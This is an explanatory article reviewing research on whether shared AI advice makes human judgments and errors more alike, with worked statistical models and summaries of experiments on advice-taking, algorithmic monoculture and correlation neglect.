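# Whether AI advice makes human decision-makers' judgments more alike

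## What it means for judgments to become more alike

Judges, doctors, writers and forecasters increasingly consult an AI system before they decide. The system may give them a risk score, a diagnosis, a draft paragraph or a probability, but they make the final decision. Because a small number of systems serve a very large number of people, decision-makers who once reached their conclusions separately now often do so after seeing the same output. Researchers in medicine, law, economics and computer science have begun to measure whether those conclusions become more alike and, if so, whether people converge on right answers or wrong ones.

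Suppose a dermatologist has to decide whether a skin lesion in a photograph is malignant or benign. An image classifier, a program trained on labelled photographs, labels the same picture, and the dermatologist sees this label when deciding. Any colleague who opens the same file sees the same label. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) collected ten datasets of roughly this form, covering skin lesions, colonoscopies, deepfake videos, news headlines, online reviews and predictions of rearrest. The datasets contain more than 41,000 judgments by 1,229 people on 3,220 cases.

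Suppose ten dermatologists look at the same lesion. Without advice, six call it malignant and four call it benign. After seeing a classifier label it malignant, nine of the ten call it malignant. Of the 45 possible pairs of doctors, 21 agreed before and 36 agree now, so agreement has risen from 47% to 80%. The three doctors who switched have corrected a mistake if the lesion is malignant and made one if it is benign, but agreement is 80% in either case.

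### Agreement and error

AI advice means any output of an algorithm or model that a person sees before making the final decision, such as a score, a recommendation, a marked image or a suggested text. The unaided judgment is the one the person makes, or would make, without it. Psychologists measure the influence of advice by its weight, which is how far a person moves from the unaided judgment towards the advice, divided by the distance between the two. Someone who guesses 40, sees a recommendation of 60 and settles on 50 has given the advice a weight of 0.5. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means they adopted it. For yes-or-no judgments, the nearest equivalent is how often people switch when the advice contradicts them. In Berger and colleagues' datasets, people switched in 34% of the cases where the contradicting advice was right and in 20% of those where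 it was wrong.

Agreement is how often two people reach the same judgment on the same case. The raw percentage overstates it, because two people who merely guess will sometimes match. The statistic kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa corrects the rate of agreement for chance. It equals 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The correction can be small. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, had two language models sort 568 forecasting questions by topic. Their labels matched on 87.9% of the questions, and kappa was 0.836. The correction can also be much larger. If two radiologists each flag five scans in a hundred and have only one of those scans in common, they agree on 92 of the hundred, including 91 that neither flagged. Chance alone would produce agreement on 90.5, so kappa is only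 0.16.

That formula leaves out the truth about the patient, so it can't show whether people agree on right answers or wrong ones. To find out, a researcher needs the correct answer for each case and a measure of error correlation, which is how far two people's mistakes go in the same direction on the same cases. Spiro's version, for probability forecasts, defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, with the outcome coded 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The error correlation of two forecasters is the ordinary correlation between their two lists of errors.

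Judgments that sort cases into categories need another measure. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong option when both are wrong, so that two accurate models do not look correlated just because both are right. The same measure would work for two doctors choosing among several diagnoses. It does not work when there are only two options, because two people who both get a yes-or-no question wrong must have given the same answer. In that case, the useful measure is how often both are wrong on the same cases, compared with how often that would happen if their errors were independent.

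Agreement and error correlation can move in opposite directions. If two doctors have overlooked the same fact, advice that supplies it removes their shared mistake and leaves only errors they don't share, so agreement rises while error correlation falls. Advice containing a mistake that neither doctor would have made can raise both agreement and error correlation.

Convergence means that people's judgments of the same case differ less after they receive advice. Researchers who study texts and ideas usually call it homogenization. Advice can influence people without making their judgments more alike. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants discussed a dilemma with a language model and then wrote advice about it. Their texts resembled the messages they had received more than those the same model had sent to another participant about the same dilemma,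 so the model had clearly influenced them. But participants who had used the same company's model did not write detectably more alike, which may be because each had a different conversation. By contrast, everyone who opens a case file with a printed risk score reads the same number.

### Noise and checks

Psychologists use the word "noise" for unwanted variation between judgments that ought to be the same, such as when two judges would give the same defendant different sentences for the same offence. Reducing noise is one of the main reasons for giving people advice.

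Other arrangements depend on people making different mistakes. A check is a person or body whose task is to catch the mistakes or abuses of another, such as a court of appeal, a peer reviewer or the second reader of a mammogram. A second reader who makes exactly the same mistakes as the first catches none of them. Majority votes also depend on people making different mistakes. According to *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026), the standard conditions for a vote to improve on an individual are that individuals do better than chance and their errors do not correlate strongly.

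Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, give an example that shows how much independent judgments can add. A disease affects one person in a thousand. A doctor and an AI system each detect 70% of true cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. If only one of them has examined the patient and raised a flag, the probability of disease is 6.5%. If both raise a flag based on separate evidence, it is 83.1%. If the doctor instead copies the system's flag, the second flag adds no information and the probability is still 6.5%. Someone who sees both flags and assumes they are independent will therefore greatly overestimate the probability of disease.

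### People's errors overlap already

People who have never seen AI advice make many of the same mistakes because they trained from the same textbooks, follow the same news, and look at the same X-ray. Broomell and Budescu (2009), in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, derived the correlation between two judges from five quantities: the number of cues available, the correlation among those cues, how far the judges differentiate between them, the weights the judges attach to them, and the judges' own reliability. The correlation among the cues was central, because when all the evidence supports the same conclusion, experts reach similar judgments largely regardless of which pieces they attend to.

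The size of the overlap depends heavily on the task. Spiro gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the typical error correlation between human forecasters, citing a 2014 article on crowds by Mannes, Soll and Larrick rather than measuring it. *On the Wisdom of Crowds (of Economists)* (Diebold, Mora and Shin, 2025) measured much higher correlations among professionals who answered the US Survey of Professional Forecasters between 1968 and 2023. Their errors about economic growth correlated at 0.80 to 0.84, and their errors about inflation at 0.58 to 0.65. Some of this correlation comes from shared information, and some comes from events that surprise everyone. When a pandemic shuts the economy, every growth forecast from the quarter before is too high, however independently the forecasters worked.

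Correlations of that size leave little to gain from averaging many forecasts. Averaging five forecasters rather than using one cut the squared error by 13 to 16% for growth and by 28 to 34% for inflation, and groups of five to ten were enough to get most of the possible gain.

People and AI systems can also make the same errors independently. Berger and colleagues used their datasets to simulate a procedure in which one person and an AI system judge a case separately, and a second person, who has not seen the AI output, settles any disagreement. When the AI was wrong and the first person was right, the second person chose the wrong answer 53% of the time, even though no one's judgment had been influenced by another's. People often misjudge the same cases that a classifier does. An observer who saw only the final answers might well have attributed the result to automation bias, the tendency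 to accept a machine's output with too little scrutiny.

A study of convergence needs to compare judgments made with AI advice to unaided judgments of the same cases, either from other people or from the same people on another occasion. An error correlation of 0.5 among doctors who have seen AI advice would indicate convergence if the correlation without advice were 0.2, but divergence if it were 0.8.

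### A shared adviser, worked through

A small model makes the trade-off exact. Several people estimate the same quantity. Each person's error averages zero over many cases, has a variance of 1, and has a correlation of 0.2 with anyone else's, the middle of the range that Spiro cites. All of them see one estimate from an AI adviser. Its error also has a variance of 1, so the adviser is exactly as good as a person, and it is independent of theirs. Everybody gives the advice the same weight, w:

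final error = (1 − w) × own error + w × adviser's error

The variances of independent errors add up once one has squared the weights, so each person's final error has the variance

(1 − w)² + w²

The covariance between two people's final errors has two parts. Their own errors, each scaled down by 1 − w, contribute 0.2(1 − w)². The adviser's error is the same number in both judgments and contributes the whole of w². The covariance is therefore

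0.2(1 − w)² + w²

Take w = 0.5, the weight that minimizes the variance of each person's error. The variance is now 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, half of what it was. (It would return to 1 for a person who simply copied the advice.) The covariance is 0.05 + 0.25 = 0.3, so the error correlation is 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6, up from 0.2. Everyone has become more accurate, but people now share many more of the errors that remain.

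Their disagreements have also shrunk, regardless of the adviser's quality. Each person's final judgment includes the same contribution from the adviser, so the difference between two people's final judgments is their original difference multiplied by 1 − w. At w = 0.5, the gap between any two people halves, even if the number the adviser gives them is random.

Whether a shared adviser makes a group's average judgment more accurate depends on the size of the group. The variance of the average error of n people equals the covariance plus (variance − covariance)/n, the formula that Diebold and colleagues apply to economists. As the group grows, private mistakes cancel and only the shared ones remain. The variance is 0.2 + 0.8/n for unaided people and 0.3 + 0.2/n for people who give the advice a weight of 0.5. The two are equal at n = 6, so the shared adviser lowers the variance for smaller panels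 and raises it for larger ones.

| Variance of the group's average error (lower is better) | Unaided | w = 0.2 | w = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 person | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| 3 people | 0.47 | 0.34 | 0.37 |
| 6 people | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| 12 people | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.32 |
| Very many people | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.30 |
| Error correlation between two people | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.60 |

At w = 0.2 groups of every size gain, and under these assumptions the same holds for any weight up to one third. The table also shows a conflict between individual and group accuracy. Groups of three or more do better when their members give the advice a weight of 0.2 than when they give it 0.5, the best weight for each individual, and for a very large group the ideal weight is only one sixth. But a forecaster who cuts the weight from 0.5 to 0.2 increases the variance of their own error from 0.5 to 0.68, and the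 group benefits only if someone averages the forecasts, which may never happen.

### Where the model is too simple

Real people's judgments are not all equally correlated with one another. Diebold and colleagues prove that the formula for group averages still holds exactly, over all possible groups of a given size, when one uses the average variance and the average covariance.

Assuming that people average their own judgment with the advice is a more serious simplification. *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, by Helmer, Ventura and colleagues, analysed more than 100,000 observations from 49 advice experiments and separated people who compromised with the advice from those who declined it or adopted it outright. Compromise was the most common response overall, but in some studies people declined more often than they compromised. If each person in the model instead tosses a coin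 on each case to decide whether to copy the adviser or ignore it, the average weight is still 0.5, but individual variance stays at 1, error correlation rises to 0.3, and every panel of two or more does worse than it would without advice. People's choices are not quite this random. In Berger and colleagues' datasets, they took up right advice more often than wrong advice, a skill that a single fixed weight leaves out.

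The model also leaves out bias, meaning an error in the same direction on every case. If people are unbiased but the adviser's estimates are always 0.5 too high, giving the advice a weight of 0.5 makes everyone's judgments 0.25 too high, and averaging them doesn't remove that error. Panels of four or more then have a larger squared error with the advice than without it. An unbiased adviser, given the same weight, would halve a bias that people share. An adviser may also be much more accurate than a person. In the model, an adviser with an error variance below 0.2 is more accurate than the average of any number of unaided people. A panel could copy that adviser's estimates without losing accuracy, but it could then no longer serve as a check on the adviser.

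### What the competing views dispute

There are three competing views of AI advice. One is that uniform advice makes people's decisions more uniform. Another is that people keep enough independence to prevent this. The third is that the purpose of advice is to produce agreement. Much of the disagreement is about numbers assumed in the model.

Whether a panel gains from a shared adviser depends partly on how much weight people give the advice. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 participants and found that people moved 32% of the way towards the advice when the adviser's description suggested low quality, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested high quality. People do not seem to weigh AI advice very differently. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) reports an average weight of 0.38 for an enterprise AI system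 in a forecasting experiment with 69 participants. These figures are close to the model's threshold of one third. At a weight of 0.37, panels of up to 29 people gain from the shared adviser, while at 0.48 only panels of up to six do. At both weights, a bench of three judges gains and a national population of forecasters does not.

The views also differ on how much the adviser's errors overlap with people's own. Amin and colleagues define an overlap coefficient as the share of the information behind the AI output that the person already has. Overlap is high when a radiologist and a program read the same X-ray, and low when the program has searched thousands of old records and the doctor has talked to the patient. When overlap is high, the advice adds little. People who treat it as independent confirmation count the same evidence twice, a mistake known as correlation neglect, and can end up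 worse off than without the advice.

Advice helps groups much less when the adviser's errors overlap with their members' errors. Suppose the adviser's error has a correlation of 0.2 with each person's, as if the adviser were one more colleague whom everyone consults. At w = 0.5, the break-even panel then shrinks from six people to three, and even at w = 0.2, panels of more than nine become less accurate. An adviser with independent errors is most useful to people whose own errors are already strongly correlated. If that correlation is 0.8, as it is among Diebold and colleagues' growth forecasters, a weight of 0.5 raises it to 0.9, yet groups of every size become more accurate. For a very large group, the variance falls from 0.8 to 0.45. Such an adviser is hard to find. A language model that has learned from the same reports as the economists is unlikely to be one, and consulting several models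 may not help much, since Spiro found that their forecasting errors correlate strongly with one another.

The last dispute is over whether the lost variation was useful. In the model, every difference between people's judgments is an error, and these differences are useful only because errors in opposite directions cancel. In practice, a doctor may disagree with a colleague because she has felt the lesion, and two essayists can differ without either being wrong. Those who think the purpose of advice is agreement reply that a defendant who is judged wrongly gains nothing if another judge would have erred in the opposite direction.

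## The view that people pass on the uniformity of their adviser

People who worry about shared AI advice usually concede that it makes each person more accurate, but they object that everyone becomes accurate about the same things. Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2021), in *Will Humans-in-the-Loop Become Borgs?*, found that under AI advice "human choices converge toward similar responses". They compared advised people to the Borg, the cyborgs of Star Trek, with "strong individual performance but no human individuality".

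### What people know and the AI does not

Their central concept is unique human knowledge, meaning what people know that the AI does not. In a classification task, it consists of the cases that a person gets right and the AI gets wrong. Advice reduces it whenever someone who was right switches to the AI's wrong answer.

Fügener, Walzner and Gupta (2025), in *Roles of Artificial Intelligence in Collaboration with Humans*, later set out the arithmetic. Suppose the AI is right on a share p of cases, and a person working alone is right on a share h, whether or not the AI is. Someone who would have been wrong adopts right advice with probability r. Someone who would have been right gives in to wrong advice with probability s. Then

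change in accuracy = p(1 − h)r − (1 − p)hs

In Berger and colleagues' datasets, the switching rates were 34% for right advice and 20% for wrong advice. At those rates, a person who is right 68% of the time, advised by an AI that is right 77% of the time, would gain 8.4 percentage points of accuracy and lose 3.1, ending at 73%. The loss comes from unique human knowledge, the cases where only the person is right, which would shrink from 15.6% of all cases to 12.5%.

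An individual benefits from this overall. A group benefits less, because the gains all come in cases the AI gets right, where every colleague who sees the advice can make the same gains. The losses come in cases where only a person could have corrected the AI.

### The image experiment and its crowds

The data come from an online experiment in August 2019, which Fügener, Walzner and Gupta describe in detail. The 458 American participants sorted the same 100 photographs into ten categories, such as a breed of dog, with 13 example pictures for each category. They earned five cents for every correct answer. Of the participants, 146 worked alone, 160 saw the category recommended by an image classifier from 2016, and 152 saw both the recommendation and the probability that the classifier had assigned to it. The classifier was right on 77 of the photographs.

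In the 2021 paper's simulations, groups of advised people were far less effective than groups of unaided people. The 2025 paper reused the data to simulate randomly drawn groups of one to ten participants. It fitted straight lines relating each group's accuracy to the classifier's expected accuracy on an image. The table applies those lines to an image of roughly average difficulty for the classifier and to a hard one.

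| Accuracy of the group | Unaided | Advised | Advised, with probability shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Classifier 77% likely to be right** | | | |
| 1 person | 68% | 81% | 80% |
| 3 people | 76% | 84% | 85% |
| 6 people | 83% | 84% | 87% |
| 10 people | 87% | 84% | 87% |
| **Classifier 40% likely to be right** | | | |
| 1 person | 56% | 54% | 55% |
| 3 people | 65% | 55% | 58% |
| 6 people | 75% | 54% | 62% |
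| 10 people | 81% | 53% | 62% |

On the average image, one advised person is far more accurate than one unaided person, but adding more advised people barely improves accuracy. In groups of seven or more, unaided people are more accurate than advised people. On the hard image, ten advised people are no more accurate than one, whereas ten unaided people reach 81% accuracy.

The last column complicates the Borg claim. Participants who saw the classifier's probability were about as accurate individually as those who saw only its recommendation, but on the average image their groups of ten matched the unaided groups. They had given less weight to wrong advice, and slightly less to right advice. So part of the loss came from how the classifier presented its advice, but on the hard image these groups were still 19 points behind the unaided groups. As another remedy, Fügener and colleagues proposed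 personalizing the advice so that people do not all receive the same recommendation, and they reported that this worked well for both individuals and simulated crowds.

One limitation of these experiments is that the participants never met. They answered alone, and a computer pooled their answers afterwards. This matters little for an institution that counts votes or averages forecasts, because it pools answers the same way. It matters more for a committee, whose members can talk one another out of a mistake or into one, and only experiments with real advised groups can show which happens more often. The participants were also amateurs paid for their own accuracy, so they had no reason to protect the group's.

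Berger and colleagues provide mixed support for this view. Their alternative to advice, which uses separate judgments and a tie-breaker, was more accurate than advice in all ten datasets, by 4.45 percentage points overall. This is a good argument for keeping judgments separate. But the alternative did better mainly because advised people too often rejected correct advice, which they wouldn't do if they simply passed on their adviser's judgments. When the AI was wrong, advised people were about 12 points more accurate than the alternative procedure.

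### A race between accuracy and diversity

*Metawisdom of the Crowd* (2023) describes many group decisions as a race between individual accuracy and the diversity of predictions. A group improves if its members' average error falls faster than their diversity. For numerical estimates, an identity makes this exact:

squared error of the group's average = average squared error of its members − variance of their estimates

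Suppose the true value is 100 and two people guess 90 and 120. Their average is 105, so the group's squared error, measured from that average, is 25. Both then see an estimate of 112 and move halfway towards it, to 101 and 116. The average of their individual squared errors falls from 250 to 128.5, but the variance of their estimates falls further, from 225 to 56.25. The group's squared error therefore rises to 72.25.

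Diverse but poorly informed judgments can be valuable for this reason. *Metawisdom of the Crowd* gives the example of households, which know little macroeconomics and focus on their own circumstances. Together they predicted the inflation surge of 2021–2022, while central bankers and other experts played it down.

### Two firms and one ranking

A shared algorithm can make firms that compete for staff worse off, even though they do not pool their judgments. Critics had long compared reliance on one algorithm to planting a single crop, which one disease can destroy. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that this reliance can do harm even without such a shock.

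In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm ranks the candidates using either its own human evaluator, whose mistakes are independent of those made by the other firm's evaluator, or an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. The firms choose in random order, and each hires the highest-ranked candidate still available.

Suppose there are three candidates, worth 100, 50 and 0 to whoever hires them. The rankings contain random mistakes that follow the Mallows model, in which each additional pair of candidates in the wrong order makes a ranking less likely by a fixed factor. Let the factor be 2 for the human evaluators and 2.17 for the algorithm. An evaluator then puts the best candidate first 57% of the time and the algorithm does so 60% of the time. The expected value of a firm's hire is as follows:

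| | Other firm uses its own evaluator | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm uses its own evaluator** | 62.1 | 61.5 |
| **Firm uses the algorithm** | 63.8 | 61.8 |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other firm does, so both adopt it and end up with 61.8. They could have had 62.1 if both had kept their own evaluators. When the firms share a ranking, both miss the best candidate if that ranking puts her last, which happens 12.7% of the time. With separate evaluators, both miss her 11.6% of the time, even though each evaluator is less accurate than the algorithm.

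Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that for any level of human accuracy, some more accurate algorithm produces this trap, provided two conditions hold. The first is that when two equally accurate rankings disagree about the top candidate, each ranking's first choice is better, on average, than its second. The second is that the firm hiring second does better when the firm hiring first has used a less accurate ranking. In their example, if the first condition holds, a committee with two posts to fill should hire its top candidate and rank the others afresh the next day, rather than appoint the runner-up.

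The theorem shows that the harm is possible, not that it is common or large. Both conditions always hold in the Mallows model, but under another standard model of ranking, sharing an algorithm makes no difference. In one of the paper's examples the loss is about 4%, and in another, with three firms, each firm's expected value is 0.551 instead of 0.552. A much more accurate algorithm leaves everyone better off. Kleinberg and Raghavan can also construct cases where sharing turns a positive total value negative, and warn that small losses could persist unnoticed for a long time.

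Another objection is that the theorem concerns algorithms that decide. A firm in the model hires the first available name on the list, but a recruiter who receives the list as advice can override it. Suppose each recruiter in the example follows the algorithm's ranking on a random share of occasions and their own on the rest. The two hires are then worth more in total than without the algorithm, as long as that share is below about 80%. Their total value is highest at about 40%, because the best arrangement is for only one firm to use the algorithm. Similarly, Kleinberg and Raghavan compute that when five firms hire in a fixed order and the algorithm is only slightly better than people, only the first firm should use it.

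That makes the theorem much less alarming for advice, but it still matters for two reasons. Each firm still gains by following the algorithm more often, whatever the other does, so competition pushes both towards full adoption. The calculation also assumes that recruiters who override the algorithm use the ranking they would have made without it, which may be impossible once they have read the algorithm's list.

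### Counting the same evidence twice

Advice can make people's errors more alike even when it contains no new mistakes. Amin and colleagues model evidence as a large number of small, independent clues. The person's judgment summarizes one set of clues, and the AI output summarizes another, possibly overlapping, set. An ideal reasoner allows for the overlap, so extra information can never make her less accurate, but someone with correlation neglect counts the shared clues twice.

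Suppose a doctor estimates the size of a tumour from ten equally informative clues, five from an X-ray and five from examining the patient. She has no prior expectation about the size. A program reads the same X-ray and reports the average of the same five clues, so its output adds no new information. If she treats that output as a second opinion, she gives each X-ray clue double weight. If each clue's error has a variance of 1, the variance of her error rises from 0.100 to 0.111, although she believes it has fallen to 0.067.

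Amin and colleagues model one decision-maker, but the same arithmetic applies to two. Suppose a second doctor reads the same X-ray but gets five different clues from his own examination of the patient. Without the program, the two doctors' errors have a correlation of 0.5, because half of their clues are the same. If the program leads both doctors to double-count the X-ray, the correlation rises to 0.8. Both become less accurate, more confident and more alike, purely because the program has given extra weight to the errors they already shared.

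Whether a more accurate AI solves the problem depends on how much its information overlaps with the person's. Suppose the doctor already has three-quarters of the program's clues. If the program has four clues, her error variance with it is 0.102, slightly worse than without it. If it has twelve, the three new clues more than make up for the double-counting, and her error variance falls to 0.083. Amin and colleagues derive the general pattern. When overlap is low, advice helps even people who neglect the correlation. At intermediate levels, advice from a weak AI does harm, but advice from a strong one helps. When overlap is high, the best arrangement is always either the person alone or the AI alone.

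They also argue that the overlap depends more on the field than on the generation of AI. A newer model that extracts more clues from the same records will find roughly the same proportion of familiar ones. The overlap changes if the model gets data from a new source, such as a different kind of sensor, or if the person starts looking at different things.

Amin and colleagues assume correlation neglect in their model. They cite earlier experiments in which people treated overlapping sources as independent, and a study in which AI predictions made radiologists' diagnoses worse in some circumstances.

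People may also prefer an adviser who shares their errors. In *Effective but untrustworthy*, Shirasuna, Honda and Kagawa (2025) asked 512 people in Japan to judge whether dark tiles covered more than half of an image presented as a patient's cell. Most participants leaned towards answering yes. They then repeated the task with advice from a fictional AI that was either accurate or biased in one direction.

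People's judgments tended to shift in the direction of the AI's bias. When the AI leaned strongly towards yes, accuracy on the difficult images fell from about 65% to 51%. An AI that leaned moderately towards no cancelled out much of people's own bias, and accuracy reached 74%, close to the 76% that people achieved with accurate advice. Yet participants tended to consider an AI more trustworthy if it shared their bias. The instructions told them to base their answers on the AI's judgment, so the experiment probably overstates how far people would follow such advice without being told to.

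### From shared answers to shared reasoning

Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2026), in *The homogenizing effect of large language models on human expression and thought*, extend the argument from people's conclusions to how people reach them. Language models learn the most common patterns in their training text, which over-represents dominant languages and viewpoints. Further training on answers that people rate highly reduces the variety of the models' output. Hundreds of millions of people then use the same few models, adopt some of their phrasing and arguments, and write text that developers use to train later models.

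Textbooks and search engines also spread the same material to many people. Sourati and colleagues argue that readers had to work through that material and adapt it to their own thinking, whereas a language model can provide a complete chain of reasoning. If so, people could reason in the same way even when they examine different evidence.

Some of the evidence in their article concerns only the models. When researchers gave the older model GPT-3.5 questionnaires about values 1,000 times, its answers varied much less than those of people from different cultures. Results about people's own opinions are more relevant. When researchers set up a model to favour or oppose social media, participants who wrote with it tended to adopt its position in their texts, and their own attitudes shifted in later surveys. This shows that a model can influence people's opinions, but people would converge only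 if most of them used models with similar leanings. Experiments that compare the texts of many writers test convergence more directly.

The article also reports that when language models polish people's writing, the text reveals less about their personality, age or politics. This may protect privacy, but it could also remove useful warnings, such as the simplified grammar and repetition that can be early signs of Alzheimer's disease. Sourati and colleagues accept that diversity makes coordination harder, and that a standard language can reduce prejudice against people who speak a dialect.

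### What this would mean for checks

If this view is right, using the same adviser at several stages weakens the checks between them. Suppose a company asks a language model how to account for an unusual transaction, and the answer leaves out a relevant rule. The company's auditor consults the same model, and so does a court when a shareholder sues. All three could miss the rule, and each might take the others' agreement as confirmation.

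The danger is easy to overlook because each person may have become better at the job. Suppose that a radiologist working alone misses 20% of tumours, and that two work independently, so the share that both miss is 4%. The hospital then gives both a program that marks 90% of tumours. With its help, each radiologist misses only 5% of the marked tumours but 70% of the unmarked ones, because the lack of a mark is reassuring. Each now misses 11.5% of all tumours, down from 20%, but the share that both miss has risen to 5.1%, and nearly all of these are tumours that the program didn't mark.

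These figures are invented, and changing one of them can reverse the result. If each radiologist missed 60% of the unmarked tumours instead of 70%, the share that both missed would be 3.8%, and the program would have made the pair safer. Whether a shared adviser weakens a check can therefore depend on how vigilant people stay when the advice gives them no reason to look again.

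## The view that people in the loop keep their independence

Defenders of keeping a "human in the loop", a person who has the final say over a system's output, expect that person to filter its advice. If they are right, people advised by the same system need not adopt its judgments, because they may favour their own opinions, have information the system lacks, have goals it doesn't take into account, or trust it to different degrees.

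### People favour their own opinions

Much of the evidence comes from judge–adviser experiments, in which participants make an estimate, see an adviser's estimate and then give a final answer. Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, asked 30 students for the dates of 15 historical events, such as the opening of the Suez Canal. The students then saw estimates by other students and could revise their own, with a bonus for accuracy. The advisers were slightly more accurate than the participants, so averaging the two estimates would have been sensible. Yet participants gave the advice an average weight of 0.27, where 0.5 means equal weight, and 28 of the 30 averaged below 0.5.

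Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, used the term "egocentric discounting" for people's tendency to give their own estimate more weight than an adviser's. Yaniv argues that people do this because they can recall the reasons for their own estimate but cannot see the adviser's. If so, people who know more should discount advice more, and the more accurate half of the participants did, giving the advice a weight of 0.20 compared with 0.33 for the less accurate half.

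In another of Yaniv's experiments, a computer produced the advice by adding years to the participant's own estimate or subtracting them. Participants gave more weight to advice that pointed towards the truth, although nobody told them which advice did. This is good evidence for the independence view, because it suggests that people's own knowledge helps them resist wrong advice.

Discounting advice still reduces accuracy. With hindsight, the best average weight in the first experiment would have been 0.44, but adding the missing 0.17 to every weight would have reduced errors by only 3 to 6%. Yaniv et al. (2012), however, call the loss considerable, especially when several opinions are available, because people give about the same total weight to eight opinions as to two. *Behavioural responses to advice contexts*, a thesis chapter, argues that discounting looks irrational only in the laboratory,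 because outside it, trusting advice too much can have very bad results.

### What people know and the system does not

A person may also override a system because it has missed something. Caplin, Deming and colleagues (2024), in *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI*, assume, rather than find, that workers will contribute knowledge of the context and an ability to handle unusual cases.

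In *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026) examined how well people filter a language model's answers. They reanalysed ChatBench, an experiment in which online workers answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. The workers first chose an answer and stated their confidence. They then saw a response from GPT-4o or the weaker Llama-3.1-8b, both released in 2024, and gave a final answer. Across 2,199 pairs of answers from 315 workers, accuracy rose from 61% on the first answer to 82% on the final one.

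| | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8b |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of answers | 1,160 | 1,039 |
| Accuracy of the model alone | 88.4% | 78.7% |
| Accuracy of workers with the model | 85.1% | 79.5% |
| Worker finally right, model wrong | 51 | 74 |
| Worker finally wrong, model right | 89 | 66 |

GPT-4o was wrong about 135 times, and workers still reached the right answer in 51 of those cases (38%). With Llama, the share was about a third. Workers did not always accept the model's answer, but those with GPT-4o would have been more accurate if they had.

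Kong and colleagues estimate that workers gave the AI's evidence only about a quarter of the weight that an ideal Bayesian reasoner would. They expressed evidence as log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability that an answer is right to the probability that it is wrong, because independent pieces of evidence add up in this form. They calculated the worker's log-odds from her stated confidence, and the model's from its success rate when it answered the same question up to 50 times. For each model, they then used logistic regression to find the weights on these two numbers that best predicted whether the worker's final answer was right.

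A Bayesian would give less weight to evidence that she already had, so the researchers also needed to know how much the model's evidence overlapped with the workers'. They solved for four unknowns: the overlap for each of the two models, the workers' awareness of that overlap, and their trust, meaning the fraction of the Bayesian weight that they applied. The regressions supplied four equations, two per model, for the weights on the worker's evidence and the AI's. The researchers estimated trust at 0.285, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.246 to 0.322. A second method, which measured overlap directly by comparing people's and models' performance across questions, gave 0.254. The two methods gave very different estimates of the workers' awareness of overlap, so little can be concluded about it from these data.

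Suppose a question has only two possible answers. A worker is 70% sure of hers, which gives log-odds of 0.85. A model that is right 90% of the time on this question gives the other answer, with log-odds of 2.20. If their evidence does not overlap, a Bayesian would switch to the model's answer. At a trust of 0.285, the model's evidence counts for only 0.63 (0.285 × 2.20), which is less than 0.85, so the worker keeps her answer.

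The estimate can make workers look more stubborn than they were, because it compares them with someone who knows how reliable GPT-4o is on each question. The workers saw only the model's response, and they accepted its answer in 70% of disagreements. Even a worker who often follows the model will appear to give its evidence too little weight if they can't tell its reliable answers from its unreliable ones.

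Kong and colleagues then simulated a rule for choosing between the worker's answer and the model's, using only the worker's confidence and the model's success rate on the question. The rule selected GPT-4o's answer in 92% of disagreements and would have raised accuracy from 85.1% to 87.7%. But with Llama, the rule was 1.4 points less accurate than the real workers, probably because the workers could read the model's response and judge its reasoning. People can therefore help catch a model's errors, but that doesn't make them independent of one another, since anyone who reads the same response can notice the same flaw.

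Low trust can also protect people from the effects of double-counting evidence. In the paper's theory, a worker who counts shared evidence twice may do worse with a weak AI than alone, but only if the overlap is greater than 1 − trust/2. That threshold rises from 50% at full trust to 86% at a trust of 0.285. In ChatBench, the direct method gave an overlap of only 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for Llama, so low trust reduced the workers' accuracy and gave them little protection.

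### What people want

Some decisions have no correct answer. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants decided how much money to give to charity after talking to a language model, another person or nobody. They judged the model significantly more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but donations did not differ between the three groups. When the researchers asked the model to make the decision itself, it gave the full £97 in all 20 attempts.

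One explanation is that people have their own views about how much to give, and a persuasive adviser doesn't change them. Another is that the model gave milder advice in conversation than its own choices would suggest. Average donations also can't show whether individual donations became more alike.

### Aversion and appreciation

Psychologists have reported both unusual distrust of algorithms and unusual trust in them. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked people to forecast how well real students had done on a business degree. Some participants first saw a statistical model make 15 forecasts and learned the true results. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their bonus.

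People who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it, even though their own errors were larger than the model's. The same happened when people ranked US states by airline passengers, a task on which their errors were nearly twice the model's. In the first study, people who had seen only the model's results rated their confidence in it at 2.5 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.0 among those who had seen no results. Seeing their own mistakes did not significantly reduce people's confidence in themselves.

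Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found instead that people gave more weight to advice from an algorithm than from other people when they had no record of the algorithm's mistakes. Participants guessed a man's weight from a photograph and then saw an estimate of 163 pounds, one pound below the truth. In their final guesses, they gave the estimate a weight of 0.45 if it was labelled as coming from an algorithm and 0.30 if it was labelled as coming from other people. The estimate was an average of earlier guesses. Participants also gave more weight to algorithmic advice when predicting song rankings and romantic attraction. The 119 researchers asked to forecast the attraction result had, on average, expected participants to give the algorithm's advice less weight.

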